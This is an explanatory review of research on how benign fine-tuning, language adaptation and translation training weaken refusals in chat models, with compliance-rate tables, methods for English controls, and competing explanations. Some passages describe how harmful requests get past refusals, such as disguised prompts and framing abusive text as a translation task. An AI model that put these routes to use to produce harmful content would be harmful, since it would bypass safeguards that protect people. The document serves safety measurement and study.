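# Whether Language Adaptation Erodes Safety More Than Other Harmless Fine-Tuning

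## What is being compared, and how loss of safety is measured

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers of chat models train them further to answer questions, follow instructions, and decline to help with things like fraud or bomb-making. People who download an open model often continue training it for their own purposes. One common purpose is to make the model better in a particular language, because most open models handle English far better than Basque, Hindi or Amharic. Researchers call this *language adaptation*.

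Models often refuse fewer harmful requests after language adaptation, but they also tend to refuse fewer after training on ordinary English instructions. If a model refuses less after learning Hindi, the cause may therefore be Hindi in particular or further training of any kind. To distinguish the two, researchers need to train a second copy of the model on the same material in English and count refusals in a way that is comparable across both copies.

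### How a model comes to refuse

In the first stage, pretraining, the model reads trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) and learns to predict the next one. The resulting *base model* has no training in following or refusing requests, and it treats an instruction as text to continue. The guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) illustrates this with two versions of one small model. Given an instruction, the base version continues it and the finished version answers it.

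Everything after that goes by the name of post-training, and *Position* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate base models, uses "instruct" for any model that has been through it. *Instruction-tuned model* has the same meaning here. Post-training usually begins with instruction tuning, which keeps the next-token objective but applies it to pairs of requests and good answers. InstructGPT, an early model of this kind, learned from roughly 13,000 answers that people had written. Preference training follows. People compare several answers to the same request, a separate network learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the developers then adjust the model towards answers that score well. (Some newer methods skip the separate network and train on the comparisons directly.)

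Developers teach a model to refuse in the same two steps. They include harmful requests in the data, with a refusal as the example answer in the first step and as the preferred answer in the second. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta trained Llama-2-7b-Chat this way, with instruction tuning and then repeated rounds of preference training on safety data. After this training, the model is much more likely to answer a request for bomb instructions with a refusal than with the instructions. The model has no separate list of forbidden topics, and the weights (the model's adjustable numbers) that make a refusal likely are also used for everything else it does.

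Further training moves those weights. Write θ for the weights of the *starting model*, meaning the model as it was before the further training under study, and Δθ for the change. Given m requests uᵢ with target answers aᵢ, fine-tuning looks for

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta)$$

Each term gets smaller as the model gives a higher probability to an answer in the new data. If the new data are a thousand summaries and cooking questions, no term depends on how the model responds to a request for bomb instructions, but changes to the shared weights can still alter that response. Qi and colleagues offer two reasons why the model might become more likely to comply. It may simply forget its earlier training, as neural networks often do when they learn something new. Or the new data, in which every request gets a helpful answer, may upset the balance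 between helpfulness and caution that the developers had carefully set. The second reason could hold even for *harmless fine-tuning* (papers say "benign"), which is further training on data with no harmful content and no intent to weaken safety. Such training in English does weaken refusals. Neither reason depends on the language of the data.

### Two routes to a new language

*Continued pretraining* repeats the first stage of training with raw text in the new language. Li and Lee (2024), in *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*, trained Llama-2-7b-chat on one billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, used up to 250,000 web documents for each of seven languages, including Amharic, Burmese and Tamil. They also added 10,000 new tokens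 per language to the model's vocabulary, because a vocabulary built mainly on English splits words in other scripts into many small pieces. They report that an unmodified Qwen2.5 needs 3.48 times more steps to process a passage of Amharic.

The other route is instruction tuning on pairs in the new language. Few languages have enough pairs. Yamaguchi and colleagues count 472 hand-annotated Burmese examples in the multilingual Aya Dataset. Developers therefore tend to machine-translate English pairs, with mixed results. Translation also helps researchers because it gives them the same pairs in English and in the new language. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) relied on this for an experiment in nine languages.

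The routes could plausibly damage refusals in different ways. Raw text contains few requests with compliant answers, so forgetting is the more likely cause there. Translated pairs may also weaken refusals by training the model to comply without balancing examples of refusal.

Many language adaptation projects start with a base model, continue its pretraining, and then instruction-tune it. The base model had no refusals to lose, so comparing the final model with it cannot show that safety eroded. If the final model complies with harmful requests, the most likely explanation is that the instruction data never taught it to refuse. The question of erosion arises only when the starting model is already instruction-tuned.

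Whichever route they take, developers can update all the weights or use a cheaper method. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the usual choice. It leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product the model adds to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

The rank r is the width of the thin matrices, and α sets how strongly the addition counts. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 65,536, or 0.4% as many. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reports a 10,000-fold reduction in trainable weights for GPT-3. Freezing the original weights does not protect refusals, because the model's behaviour depends on the sum of those weights and the addition.

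LoRA also makes it easy to misjudge how hard a model has been trained. The effect of the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, depends on the ratio α/r, so Hawkins and colleagues describe their nominal rate of 0.00005 with a ratio of 8 as an effective rate of about 0.0004. Li and Lee ran LoRA twice on the same Chinese text, and the model answered 29% of Chinese prompts in Chinese after the first run and 91% after the second, which used a learning rate ten times higher.

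### Counting harmful answers

The *harmful compliance rate* is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Papers also call it the attack success rate, the fulfilment rate or the harmfulness rate. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) measures it with 440 requests, ten on each of 44 topics, from harassment and fraud to legal advice. An answer counts as fulfilment if it contains substantial content that directly helps with the request, even if it opens with an apology or a warning about ethics. Any other answer counts as refusal, including gibberish or a "sure" with nothing after it.

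That last rule matters a good deal for work on languages. When Xie and colleagues put the requests into Morse code and other encodings, most models' rates dropped by 15 to 68 points because the models could not understand the requests. On requests in Malayalam, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2's rate fell from 67% to 9%, mostly because the model's Malayalam is weak, although the drop looks like safety. If the same model then learned the language, its rate on Malayalam requests might well rise just because it could now produce a usable answer.

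Labelling answers by hand is slow, so a second language model, the *judge*, usually does it. Xie and colleagues labelled 7,040 answers themselves, used 2,640 of them to train judges and tested the judges on the rest. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with the human labels and 100 is perfect agreement, a small Mistral model they had trained for the job scored 81.0 and GPT-4o, without special training, scored 78.9. Searching the answers for stock phrases of refusal scored only 37.3. When answers are in other languages, translation can add errors. Hawkins and colleagues machine-translated such answers into English for the judge, and their reviewers found the meaning intact in 99% of a sample of Hindi answers but in only 74% of the Irish and Tagalog ones.

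Papers use different thresholds for counting an answer as unsafe. Qi and colleagues used 330 requests of their own, had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and counted only the 5s as unsafe. An answer scored 4 is safe on their scale but could well count as fulfilment on the other scale, so the difference between rates from two papers means very little.

Chance also affects the results. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words; Qi and colleagues set it to zero and Xie and colleagues to 0.7. Training is random too, for instance in the order of the examples, so careful studies train several copies with different random seeds and average the results. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, trained three copies in each condition. On one set of 400 harmful requests, the standard deviation between copies ranged from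 about 0.1 to about 4 points.

Starting models differ far more than that. Among 56 models that Xie and colleagues tested, Claude 2 and Gemini 1.5 complied with fewer than 10% of the requests, 27 models complied with between 20% and 50%, and the Mistral models complied with more than half. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a later Mistral model, 7B-Instruct-v0.3, complies with about 70% of a different set of requests, so fine-tuning could raise its compliance by at most about 30 percentage points.

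### The chat template

A model receives a conversation as one long string of text. The *chat template* is the set of markers that divides this string into parts. One kind of token opens the user's turn, another opens the assistant's, and there is often a slot at the top for standing instructions, called the system prompt. Instruction-tuned models learned to refuse with this template in place, and their refusals are surprisingly dependent on it.

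Lyu and colleagues gave Llama-2-7b-chat their 400 requests before fine-tuning it. The model complied with none of them when they used the markers and Meta's recommended safety prompt, 2.75% with the markers alone, and 11.75% in a bare text format without markers. They then fine-tuned it on grade-school mathematics, using the markers alone, and tested it again in the same three formats. The rates rose to 1%, 11% and 34%. So a researcher who tests the starting model with the safety prompt and the trained model without it will find a loss of safety that is partly due to the difference in format. Newer models may be less sensitive to format. Xie and colleagues found that leaving out the markers raised compliance by 7 to 30 points in Llama 2 and Gemma but hardly affected Llama 3.

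The template used in training matters as well, even when every test uses the standard one. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, trained small models on about 15,000 harmless English instructions, with a larger model's word probabilities as an additional target. On SORRY-Bench, their Gemma model went from 16% to 51% after training with the chat markers, but only to 19% after training on the same data without them. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, it went from 12% to 20% with the markers and 14% without them. Training with the markers reduced safety more on both tests, but the loss was 35 points on SORRY-Bench and 8 on HarmBench.

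The chat template complicates any comparison between continued pretraining and instruction tuning as routes to a new language. Raw text has no speakers, so Yamaguchi and colleagues removed the template, which marks who is speaking, during continued pretraining and put it back for testing. Instruction tuning normally keeps it throughout. If continued pretraining in Tamil reduced safety less than instruction tuning in English, the missing markers would be one possible explanation.

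### Why toxicity and truthfulness scores will not do

Several papers on language adaptation report "safety" results that do not measure refusal. Two of them use ToxiGen, a collection of statements about social groups, many of them hateful. Li and Lee let the model write and have a classifier flag toxic output, while Yamaguchi and colleagues check whether the model gives more probability to benign sentences than to harmful ones. Both scores concern offensive language, so they would not detect the harm in a politely worded guide to tax fraud. When Xie and colleagues tried a commercial toxicity scorer, Perspective API, as a judge of harmful compliance, its agreement with the human labels was 1.1 on the scale where chance is 0.

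TruthfulQA, the other common choice, contains questions that invite popular misconceptions, and the score depends on how much probability the model gives to the true answers. It is largely a test of knowledge. In *Safetywashing* (2024), an analysis of what safety benchmarks measure, scores on one version of it had an 81.2% correlation with general capability across chat models. A model that gets better at Telugu should therefore do better on TruthfulQA in Telugu, regardless of any change in its refusals. Yamaguchi and colleagues count TruthfulQA, ToxiGen and a test of implicit hate speech as measures of safety, and the models they adapted with their own method beat the starting models on all of them, in one case by 20 points. None of these tests includes requests for help with anything harmful, so the gains are not evidence that adaptation left refusals intact.

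### Separating the language from the training

Let C be the harmful compliance rate, L the language of the training data and e the language of the test requests. The *safety drift* is the change from before to after, in percentage points:

$$D(L,e) = C_{\text{after}}(L,e) - C_{\text{before}}(e)$$

The *English control* is a copy of the same starting model, trained in the same way on the same content in English. Subtracting its drift gives the *language-specific effect*:

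$$S(L,e) = D(L,e) - D(\text{English},e)$$

Suppose a model complies with 20% of a set of harmful requests in English. One copy complies with 35% after training on English data, and another complies with 40% after training on a Welsh translation of the same data. The drift is 15 points for English and 20 for Welsh, so 15 points are shared and 5 are specific to Welsh. Without the English copy, a researcher would attribute all 20 points to learning Welsh, even though 15 of them would have occurred with English data too. The Welsh-specific effect is negative if the Welsh copy loses less safety than the English one.

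The starting rate appears in both drifts and cancels, which leaves

$$S(L,e) = C_{\text{after}}(L,e) - C_{\text{after}}(\text{English},e)$$

but only if e is the same in both. This is easy to get wrong with a *training-language test*, one given in the language of the fine-tuning data (some papers say "local evaluation"). For Welsh requests, the right comparison is with the English-trained copy answering Welsh requests too. Setting the Welsh copy on Welsh requests against the English copy on English requests changes the training language and the test language at once.

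A five-point gap could also easily arise by chance in a single pair of runs. With 440 requests and one run of each copy, the gap between 35% and 40% has a standard error of about 3.3 points if the two sets of answers are independent. The error should be somewhat smaller here because both copies answer the same requests. Averaging over several training seeds reduces the effect of chance.

For the subtraction to isolate language, the two copies have to match in these respects:

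- They begin from the same starting model, because models differ so widely in how much refusal they have to lose.
- The training data have the same content, which in practice means that one set is a translation of the other.
- The amount of training is equal in examples and in passes over the data, although the same examples can come to many more tokens in Amharic than in English.
- The training objective is the same, so that raw text goes with raw text and request-answer pairs go with request-answer pairs.
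- The learning rate is the same, along with the α/r ratio if the training uses LoRA.
- Both copies face the same harmful requests in the same test language.

The chat template, in training and in testing, and the judge with its cut-off have to match too.

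## How much safety harmless English fine-tuning removes

Many studies of language adaptation have no English control. The best substitute is separate research on harmless English fine-tuning, which shows how much safety a model can lose without learning a new language. The losses range from zero to more than 40 percentage points, and the content of the data explains only part of that range.

### The first measurements

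This line of work began in 2023, when Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, two public sets of ordinary English instructions. Both models are long obsolete, but later papers still use the experiment as their starting point. The team updated all of Llama's weights in one pass over the data, using Meta's recommended settings. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which let customers choose only the number of passes.

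Harmful compliance rose in all four cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after training on Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% after Dolly. Llama-2's rose from 0.3% to 16.1% after Alpaca and from 0.6% to 12.1% after Dolly. Each model has two starting rates because each data set came with its own system prompt, which the team also used in testing before and after training. In a further run, training Llama-2 on instructions about images raised its rate from 0% to 18.8%.

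The loss was uneven across topics. The weakest topics after harmless training consistently included malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning, for both models and all the data sets. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) also report in *Learning to Stay Safe* that losses were concentrated in some categories of harm. A test set with many fraud requests will therefore tend to show a larger loss than one with few, even for the same pair of models.

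### What makes the loss larger

Qi and colleagues repeated the Alpaca run on Llama-2 with a learning rate of 0.00005 instead of 0.00002, and with batch sizes of 64, 32 and 16 instead of 128. Batch size is the number of examples used for each weight update, so a batch size of 16 gives eight times as many updates per pass as 128. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally led to more compliance with harmful requests. Qi and colleagues suggest that larger and less stable updates move the model further from its safety training. Extra passes over the data did not reliably increase harmful compliance, perhaps because an overfitted model also gets worse at writing harmful answers.

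Teaching a model a new language may require a higher learning rate than typical English fine-tuning. In Li and Lee's experiment, the model reliably answered Chinese prompts in Chinese only after the run with the higher learning rate. A successful language run could therefore cause more drift than a typical English one simply because of its higher learning rate.

The chat template can matter even more. The GSM8K maths training described earlier was one of five versions that Lyu and colleagues tried on Llama-2-7b-chat, using the same problems in different formats, with three seeds each. They tested each model in the format it was trained in. The drift on their 400 harmful requests was 8 points with the chat markers alone, 18 with the markers and Meta's safety prompt, 28 in bare text, and 41 to 42 in the two formats that used Alpaca's standard wording. According to Lyu and colleagues, Qi's team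 used one of those last two, so the format may account for part of the Llama-2 losses above.

When tested with the safety prompt, models fine-tuned with it complied with 18% of harmful requests, while models fine-tuned without it complied with only 1%. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuned models being least safe on inputs that look like their training data. If language has the same effect as format, a model fine-tuned on Hindi should lose more safety on Hindi requests than on English ones.

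The choice of harmful requests also has a large effect on the measured damage. Lyu and colleagues wrote 400 requests covering four categories in which fine-tuned models tend to fail, and tested the same models on AdvBench, an older set of 520 direct requests. With Alpaca's wording inside the chat markers, the rate rose from 4.75% to 46.4% on the 400 requests, but only from 0% to 4.6% on AdvBench. With the markers alone, the AdvBench rate hardly changed (0.19% to 0.26%). A paper that tests only on AdvBench could easily report that harmless training did no damage.

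Some harmless examples in a data set damage safety more than others. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for the harmless examples that most resemble harmful ones, comparing both the model's internal representations of the examples and the directions in which they would push the weights. Fine-tuning on small sets of these examples weakened safety considerably. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, summarise the pattern by saying that lists, bullet points and mathematical formats tend to do the most harm. Two harmless data sets of equal size may therefore reduce safety by quite different amounts because of their layout, even if they share the same subject and language.

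### How much identical runs differ

Fraser and colleagues' own experiment measured how much the random seed affects a fine-tuned model's safety. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on either Dolly or an equally large part of Alpaca (14,624 examples each). They ran each combination of model and dataset five times, changing only the seed, and tested the models on the 440 requests of SORRY-Bench after each of five passes over the data. The spread was widest for Llama after four passes over Dolly, where the harmful compliance rate ranged from 73% to 82% depending on the seed.

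The 9-point range across five runs gives a rough threshold for telling a real difference from chance. Five draws from a bell curve span about 2.3 standard deviations on average, so this range suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 5.5 points, and chance alone would produce a gap of more than 11 points about one time in twenty. Comparing the averages of five runs on each side lowers the threshold to between 5 and 6 points.

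That is a pessimistic estimate, since it uses the widest spread they found. Noise can be much smaller when rates are low. Lyu and colleagues' three runs with the chat markers alone averaged 11%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points, so by the same calculation a gap of 2 or 3 points between single runs would be meaningful there. The threshold therefore depends on the model and the format, and it can't be measured with only one run per data set. Without that measurement, it seems sensible not to interpret a gap of less than about 10 points between two single runs. By this standard the losses in Qi's experiment are real, but the gap between Alpaca and Dolly (4 points for Llama-2 and 8 for GPT-3.5 Turbo) is too small to interpret.

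Testing also adds noise. When Fraser and colleagues ran the same test five times on each model at a temperature of 0.7, the results generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the starting ones. In one pair of answers they print from a single model, the first scolds the user for a racist request and the second contains racist remarks.

The amount of training also differed between datasets with the same number of examples. Fraser and colleagues, who also used OpenAI's service, paid $37.95 for a Dolly run and $17.42 for an Alpaca run because Dolly's examples contain more tokens. The same problem arises with a text and its translation, which can also differ in token count.

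There is some doubt about what the 73% and 82% represent. The paper describes both open models as instruction-tuned, but its download links lead to the base versions. If the team trained the base versions, much of the rise in compliance would come from models learning to answer requests at all. The spread between seeds would still be informative, but the size of the rise would be a poor measure of lost safety.

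### Newer models

The clearest results across several model families come from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*. They used LoRA to train Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2 chat models on four harmless data sets, and then put 5,000 plain harmful questions to each model. They also had another model rewrite the answers in three of the data sets as itemised Markdown, with the same meaning, and trained again. These are the harmful compliance rates, in percent:

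| Training data | Llama-3 | Mistral | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 4.4 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Singapore culture | 4.1 | 21.7 | 4.4 |
| Medicine | 15.3 | 41.2 | 11.1 |
| Medicine, reformatted | 4.5 | 37.7 | 6.3 |
| Python code | 4.3 | 29.8 | 3.2 |
| Python code, reformatted | 2.7 | 21.3 | 5.7 |
| Science and maths | 3.7 | 46.7 | 5.6 |
| Science and maths, reformatted | 1.5 | 12.2 | 5.3 |

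The starting model matters at least as much as the data here. The science and maths set raised Mistral's rate by 31 points and slightly lowered Llama-3's. Only the medical data clearly made all three models less safe.

Plain questions can miss some of the damage, though, so an unchanged result on them is weak evidence that a model's safety is intact. Li and colleagues also asked 5,000 questions disguised with known tricks for getting around refusals. After training on Python code, Llama-3's rate of harmful answers stayed the same on the plain questions but rose from 37% to 73% on the disguised ones. After training on the medical data, the rate on the disguised questions reached 96%.

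The reformatted rows don't fit well with He and colleagues' finding, since itemised answers mostly made the models safer here. This may be because the rewriting changed more than the layout. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has itself had safety training, rewrote the answers, and its wording is probably closer to what the tested models would have written. He and colleagues instead picked existing examples for their resemblance to harmful data. The effect of the list format alone remains unclear.

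Small details of wording also made a difference. Thousands of answers in the Singapore data contain phrases like "as an AI". When the answers were rewritten in the style of the medical set but kept those phrases, Llama-3's rate was 3%. Without the phrases it was 39%, and it rose to 64% when the data also gave the model a role to play. Li and colleagues think the phrases evoke the identity the model acquired during safety training. Machine translation could easily alter or drop such phrases, and the translated data set would then differ from its English original in more than language.

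The most recent evidence on ordinary instructions is more reassuring. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B chat models on 1,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca, then scored the harmfulness of their responses from 1 (clear refusal) to 5. The trained models averaged between 1.00 and 1.13 on AdvBench and between 1.08 and 1.69 on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which Wang and colleagues describe as close to the models' scores before training. Training on 100 Alpaca examples selected by He and colleagues' method raised the Llama-3.1 scores by about half a point more than ordinary Alpaca did, but made little difference to the other two models.

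Newer models may still lose safety after harmless fine-tuning. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA training on GSM8K caused a substantial loss of safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though the loss was smaller than after training on harmful data. The same Llama model barely changed after training on Alpaca, but that training used only a thousand examples, and AdvBench is an insensitive test.

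Fine-tuning through a commercial service may have a different effect. Fraser and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini became less likely to comply with harmful requests after training on Alpaca or Dolly, the reverse of what Qi's team had seen with GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same two data sets. A safety evaluation appeared in OpenAI's log for the job, and Fraser and colleagues suspect that the company adds its own safeguards during or after training. Results from such services are therefore weak evidence about the effect of fine-tuning itself, and open models are the better comparison for language adaptation.

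### Forgetting refusals, or learning to comply

Qi and colleagues offered two possible causes, forgetting and an upset balance between helpfulness and caution. Later papers have developed and tested both.

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, argue that forgetting explains the loss of safety. They started from base models and used 10,000 examples to teach them to refuse, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that sound dangerous. They then trained the models on an ordinary task. After 5,000 GSM8K problems, Llama-2-7B complied with 66% of harmful requests, averaged over three test sets. It complied with 46% after 10,000 examples of Python code, and with 6% after 5,000 examples of labeling film-review sentences as positive or negative. After GSM8K training, Mistral-7B complied with 84% of harmful requests and Gemma-2B with 79%.

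The safety losses almost disappeared when the team mixed 250 of the old safety examples into the maths problems and added a term to the training objective that kept the model's predictions on those examples near their original values. Llama's rate was 0.5% instead of 66%, and its score on the maths test fell only from 24.8% to 22.0%.

Reminders to refuse would help whether the model had been forgetting its refusals or learning a new habit of complying, so the success of this remedy does not show which happened. Another of their methods used no safety examples. It only kept the model's internal states on the new data close to those of the starting model, and it held the rate after maths training to 2.7%. This result makes it likely that the damage depends on how far training moves the model, but it also fits either explanation.

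It is also unclear how well these results carry over to commercial chat models, whose safety training is much more extensive. Qi and colleagues tried something similar with GPT-3.5 Turbo, adding 250 to 1,000 refusal examples to Alpaca. The harmful compliance rate fell from 32% to around 20%, still far above the original model's 5.5%.

Fraser and colleagues have a more discriminating test. They kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the answers with ones that Llama-3.2-1B had written, and trained the same model on those. Harmful compliance rose far less than with the original answers, and after one pass over the Dolly questions it even fell. If a steady diet of helpful answers were enough to teach compliance, the model's own helpful answers should have done similar damage. The result fits forgetting better, since a model that trains on its own answers has little to change. (The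 doubt about whether this was a base model applies here too. A base model's own answers would be poor lessons in following instructions, which could also explain the low rates.)

Wang and colleagues argue for a narrower version of learned compliance, in which helpful answers weaken safety only when the model would initially have refused the request. Training then replaces a refusal with an answer, and this change can spread from harmless requests to harmful ones. They tested this with four data sets that had identical harmless answers but differed in how often Llama-3.1-8B initially refused the requests. Before training, the model's harm score on AdvBench was 1.01. As the share of requests it initially refused rose from 6% to 88%, the score after training rose from 1.07 to 2.03. Training on the same answers paired with ordinary requests gave a score of 1.00.

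Since the answers and the amount of training were the same, this is good evidence that a learned habit of compliance can weaken safety. However, there was only one seed per data set, and the effect does not always occur. In other experiments, data sets in which the model had refused almost every request did little damage to safety, apparently because some superficial feature of the requests let the model learn a narrow exception.

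Ordinary data contain very few requests that a model would refuse, which weakens this account. Llama-3.1-8B refused 3% of a sample of Alpaca instructions. That may explain why Alpaca did it so little harm, but the account cannot explain the losses after GSM8K. A chat model has no reason to refuse a grade-school maths problem, so the training has hardly any refusals to overwrite, yet Llama-2's compliance with Lyu and colleagues' 400 requests rose by 8 to 42 points, depending on the format. Something closer to forgetting must have caused at least that part of the drift.

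Other papers try to explain why fine-tuning removes refusals so easily. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several proposals, including that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, and that a model tends to revert towards its pretrained behaviour because pretraining used so much more data. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues instead that harmless training disrupts a specific mechanism near the model's output that turns answers into refusals. These proposals mostly describe how forgetting happens, so they are compatible with forgetting as an explanation.

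If forgetting is the main cause of the safety loss, training on a new language such as Amharic should remove more safety than training on English, to the extent that it changes the weights more. A larger change seems plausible because the model is worse at predicting Amharic and has more to correct. If learned compliance is the main cause, the language should matter only if the starting model refuses harmless requests more often in that language than in English.

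### The range of drift in English

When open chat models that their developers had trained to refuse are fine-tuned on harmless English data, their drift on plain harmful requests in English ranges from about −1 to +42 points. Rewriting the answers in that data, while keeping them harmless, widens the range to −4 to +60 points.

Drift varies widely between starting models, but a single model can also cover most of this range. After training on the same maths problems, Llama-2-7b-Chat barely drifted on AdvBench with the chat markers alone, but drifted by about 42 points in Alpaca's format on requests chosen from the weakest categories. Li and colleagues' Mistral model drifted by 6 to 31 points on the four original data sets, while their Llama-3 and Qwen2 models stayed between −1 and +11. Budathoki and colleagues' Gemma model drifted by 3 or 35 points on SORRY-Bench, depending only on whether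 the training used the chat markers. A 20-point rise after training on Basque would therefore be unremarkable in Mistral or Llama-2, but in Llama-3 or Qwen2 it would be nearly twice the largest rise that Li and colleagues found in those models with unaltered English data.

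## Translation training compared with other tasks

Translation is the ordinary fine-tuning task closest to language adaptation, because its training data contain a second language. In *Multitask-Bench*, Jan, Aldahoul and colleagues (2025) compared translation with three other tasks and concluded that training on code and on translation weakens safety most. If so, training on a second language might itself weaken safety. Their results support the claim about code, but translation did not clearly do more harm than the other two tasks, and much of its harm appeared on test prompts that were themselves translation requests.

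### Four tasks and six models

Jan and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 1,000 harmless examples of one task at a time. The summarization data came from scientific papers, the code from GitHub, and the classification data from stock-market headlines and tweets labelled by sentiment. The translation data went only from French to English. Jan and colleagues call the models before fine-tuning "base models", but all six refused every harmful request for text, so they were clearly instruction-tuned.

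The team tested each model on about 205 harmful prompts, roughly 50 for each task. GPT-4o judged whether the model had answered or refused, and on the three main models it agreed with the majority of three human annotators 92% to 97% of the time. The paper's 2024 preprint, *Multitask Mayhem*, gives the rates for each kind of prompt. Weighting the four kinds equally produces these harmful compliance rates, in percent:

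| Model | Before training | After summarization | After code | After translation | After classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39 | 40 | 51 | 48 | 37 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 11 | 11 | 18 | 13 | 16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 36 | 71 | 54 | 48 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 12 | 18 | 73 | 18 | 14 |
| Gemma-1.1-7b | 36 | 45 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Phi-3-mini | 24 | 50 | 80 | 50 | 49 |

Averaged over the six models, the drift was 33 points after training on code, 11 after translation, 9 after classification and 7 after summarization. Translation was clearly second only in GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1. In the other four models, summarization or classification caused at least as much drift as translation.

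Chance could easily produce gaps of 2 to 4 points. Jan and colleagues report one training run for each model and task. When they ran three trials of GPT-4o-mini in a single condition, its overall rate ranged from 14.6% to 18.5%. The paper's ranking is also inconsistent, with code and translation listed as the most damaging tasks in the abstract but translation and classification in the conclusion.

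Training on code damaged safety about three times as much as training on translation, even though it taught no human language. The judge's instructions set a somewhat low bar for compliance by counting unfinished malicious code as an answer, but this cannot explain most of the effect. After code training, Llama-2's compliance rose from 6% to 92% on requests for harmful code, but also from 18% to 100% on translation prompts and from 22% to 93% on classification prompts.

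Training on code is not always so harmful. *Picky LLMs* reports that training on Python code hardly changed how Llama-3 and Qwen2 responded to plain harmful questions, and Alssum and colleagues measured a larger loss of safety after maths than after code. The ranking of tasks therefore depends partly on which data set is used to represent each task.

Other studies confirm that training on a narrow task tends to weaken safety, but the evidence for where translation ranks still comes from Jan and colleagues' six models, all released by 2024. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) reports more harmful answers in all 11 categories of its test after Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 chat models were trained on reasoning and medical tasks. In *SafeGene* (2026), average compliance over five model families and four tasks rose from 32% to 40%. This rise is close to the drift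 Jan and colleagues found for everything except code, although the tests differ. *DataRx* (2026), which covers Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, disputes an earlier conclusion that well-meaning users are unlikely to make a model unsafe through task-specific training.

### Harmful prompts in the form of a translation request

Jan and colleagues matched the format of the harmful prompts to each task. The text prompts are direct requests for content such as hate speech, and the code prompts are requests for malware. In a translation prompt, the model has to translate an abusive French message into English. In a classification prompt, it has to answer a multiple-choice question, such as which of two ways to forge documents is better, or whether an insulting stereotype fits men or women.

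The models trained to translate French into English therefore spent about a quarter of the safety test translating French into English. These are their rates before and after that training, in percent:

| Model | Text prompts | Code prompts | Translation prompts | Classification prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 → 4 | 12 → 6 | 92 → 92 | 52 → 91 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0 → 0 | 8 → 0 | 14 → 8 | 23 → 43 |
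| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 → 0 | 39 → 26 | 29 → 98 | 80 → 91 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0 → 0 | 6 → 12 | 18 → 33 | 22 → 27 |
| Gemma-1.1-7b | 0 → 2 | 57 → 41 | 24 → 100 | 62 → 35 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0 → 2 | 10 → 18 | 61 → 100 | 24 → 78 |

Translation training made almost no difference to compliance with direct requests for harmful text or code. Average compliance rose by 1 point on the text prompts and fell by 5 on the code prompts. All of the 11-point average drift comes from the translation and classification prompts, where the drift was 32 and 17 points respectively. Testing the same models only on direct requests, as most safety tests do, would have made translation training look harmless.

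The form of the prompt also matters before any fine-tuning. The six starting models answered none of the text prompts but 40% of the translation prompts on average, ranging from 14% for Gemini to 92% for GPT-4o-mini. Part of this difference could be because the two groups of prompts cover different topics.

Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, removed that difference by using the same 1,357 harmful texts in nine harmless tasks. They tested nine chat models without training them further. On average, the models produced harmful output for 51% of the texts when asked to translate them, 40% when asked to summarize them, and 7% when asked to write posts on the same topic about an invented ethnic group. The translation rate was 96% for Qwen3 and 61% for Gemini 3 Pro.

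The likely reason is that safety training mostly teaches models to refuse requests with a harmful purpose. "Translate this" has no harmful purpose, even when the text the user supplies is harmful. The scoring also widens the gap, because a faithful translation of a harmful text counts as harmful, whereas the posts required the models to write new abuse.

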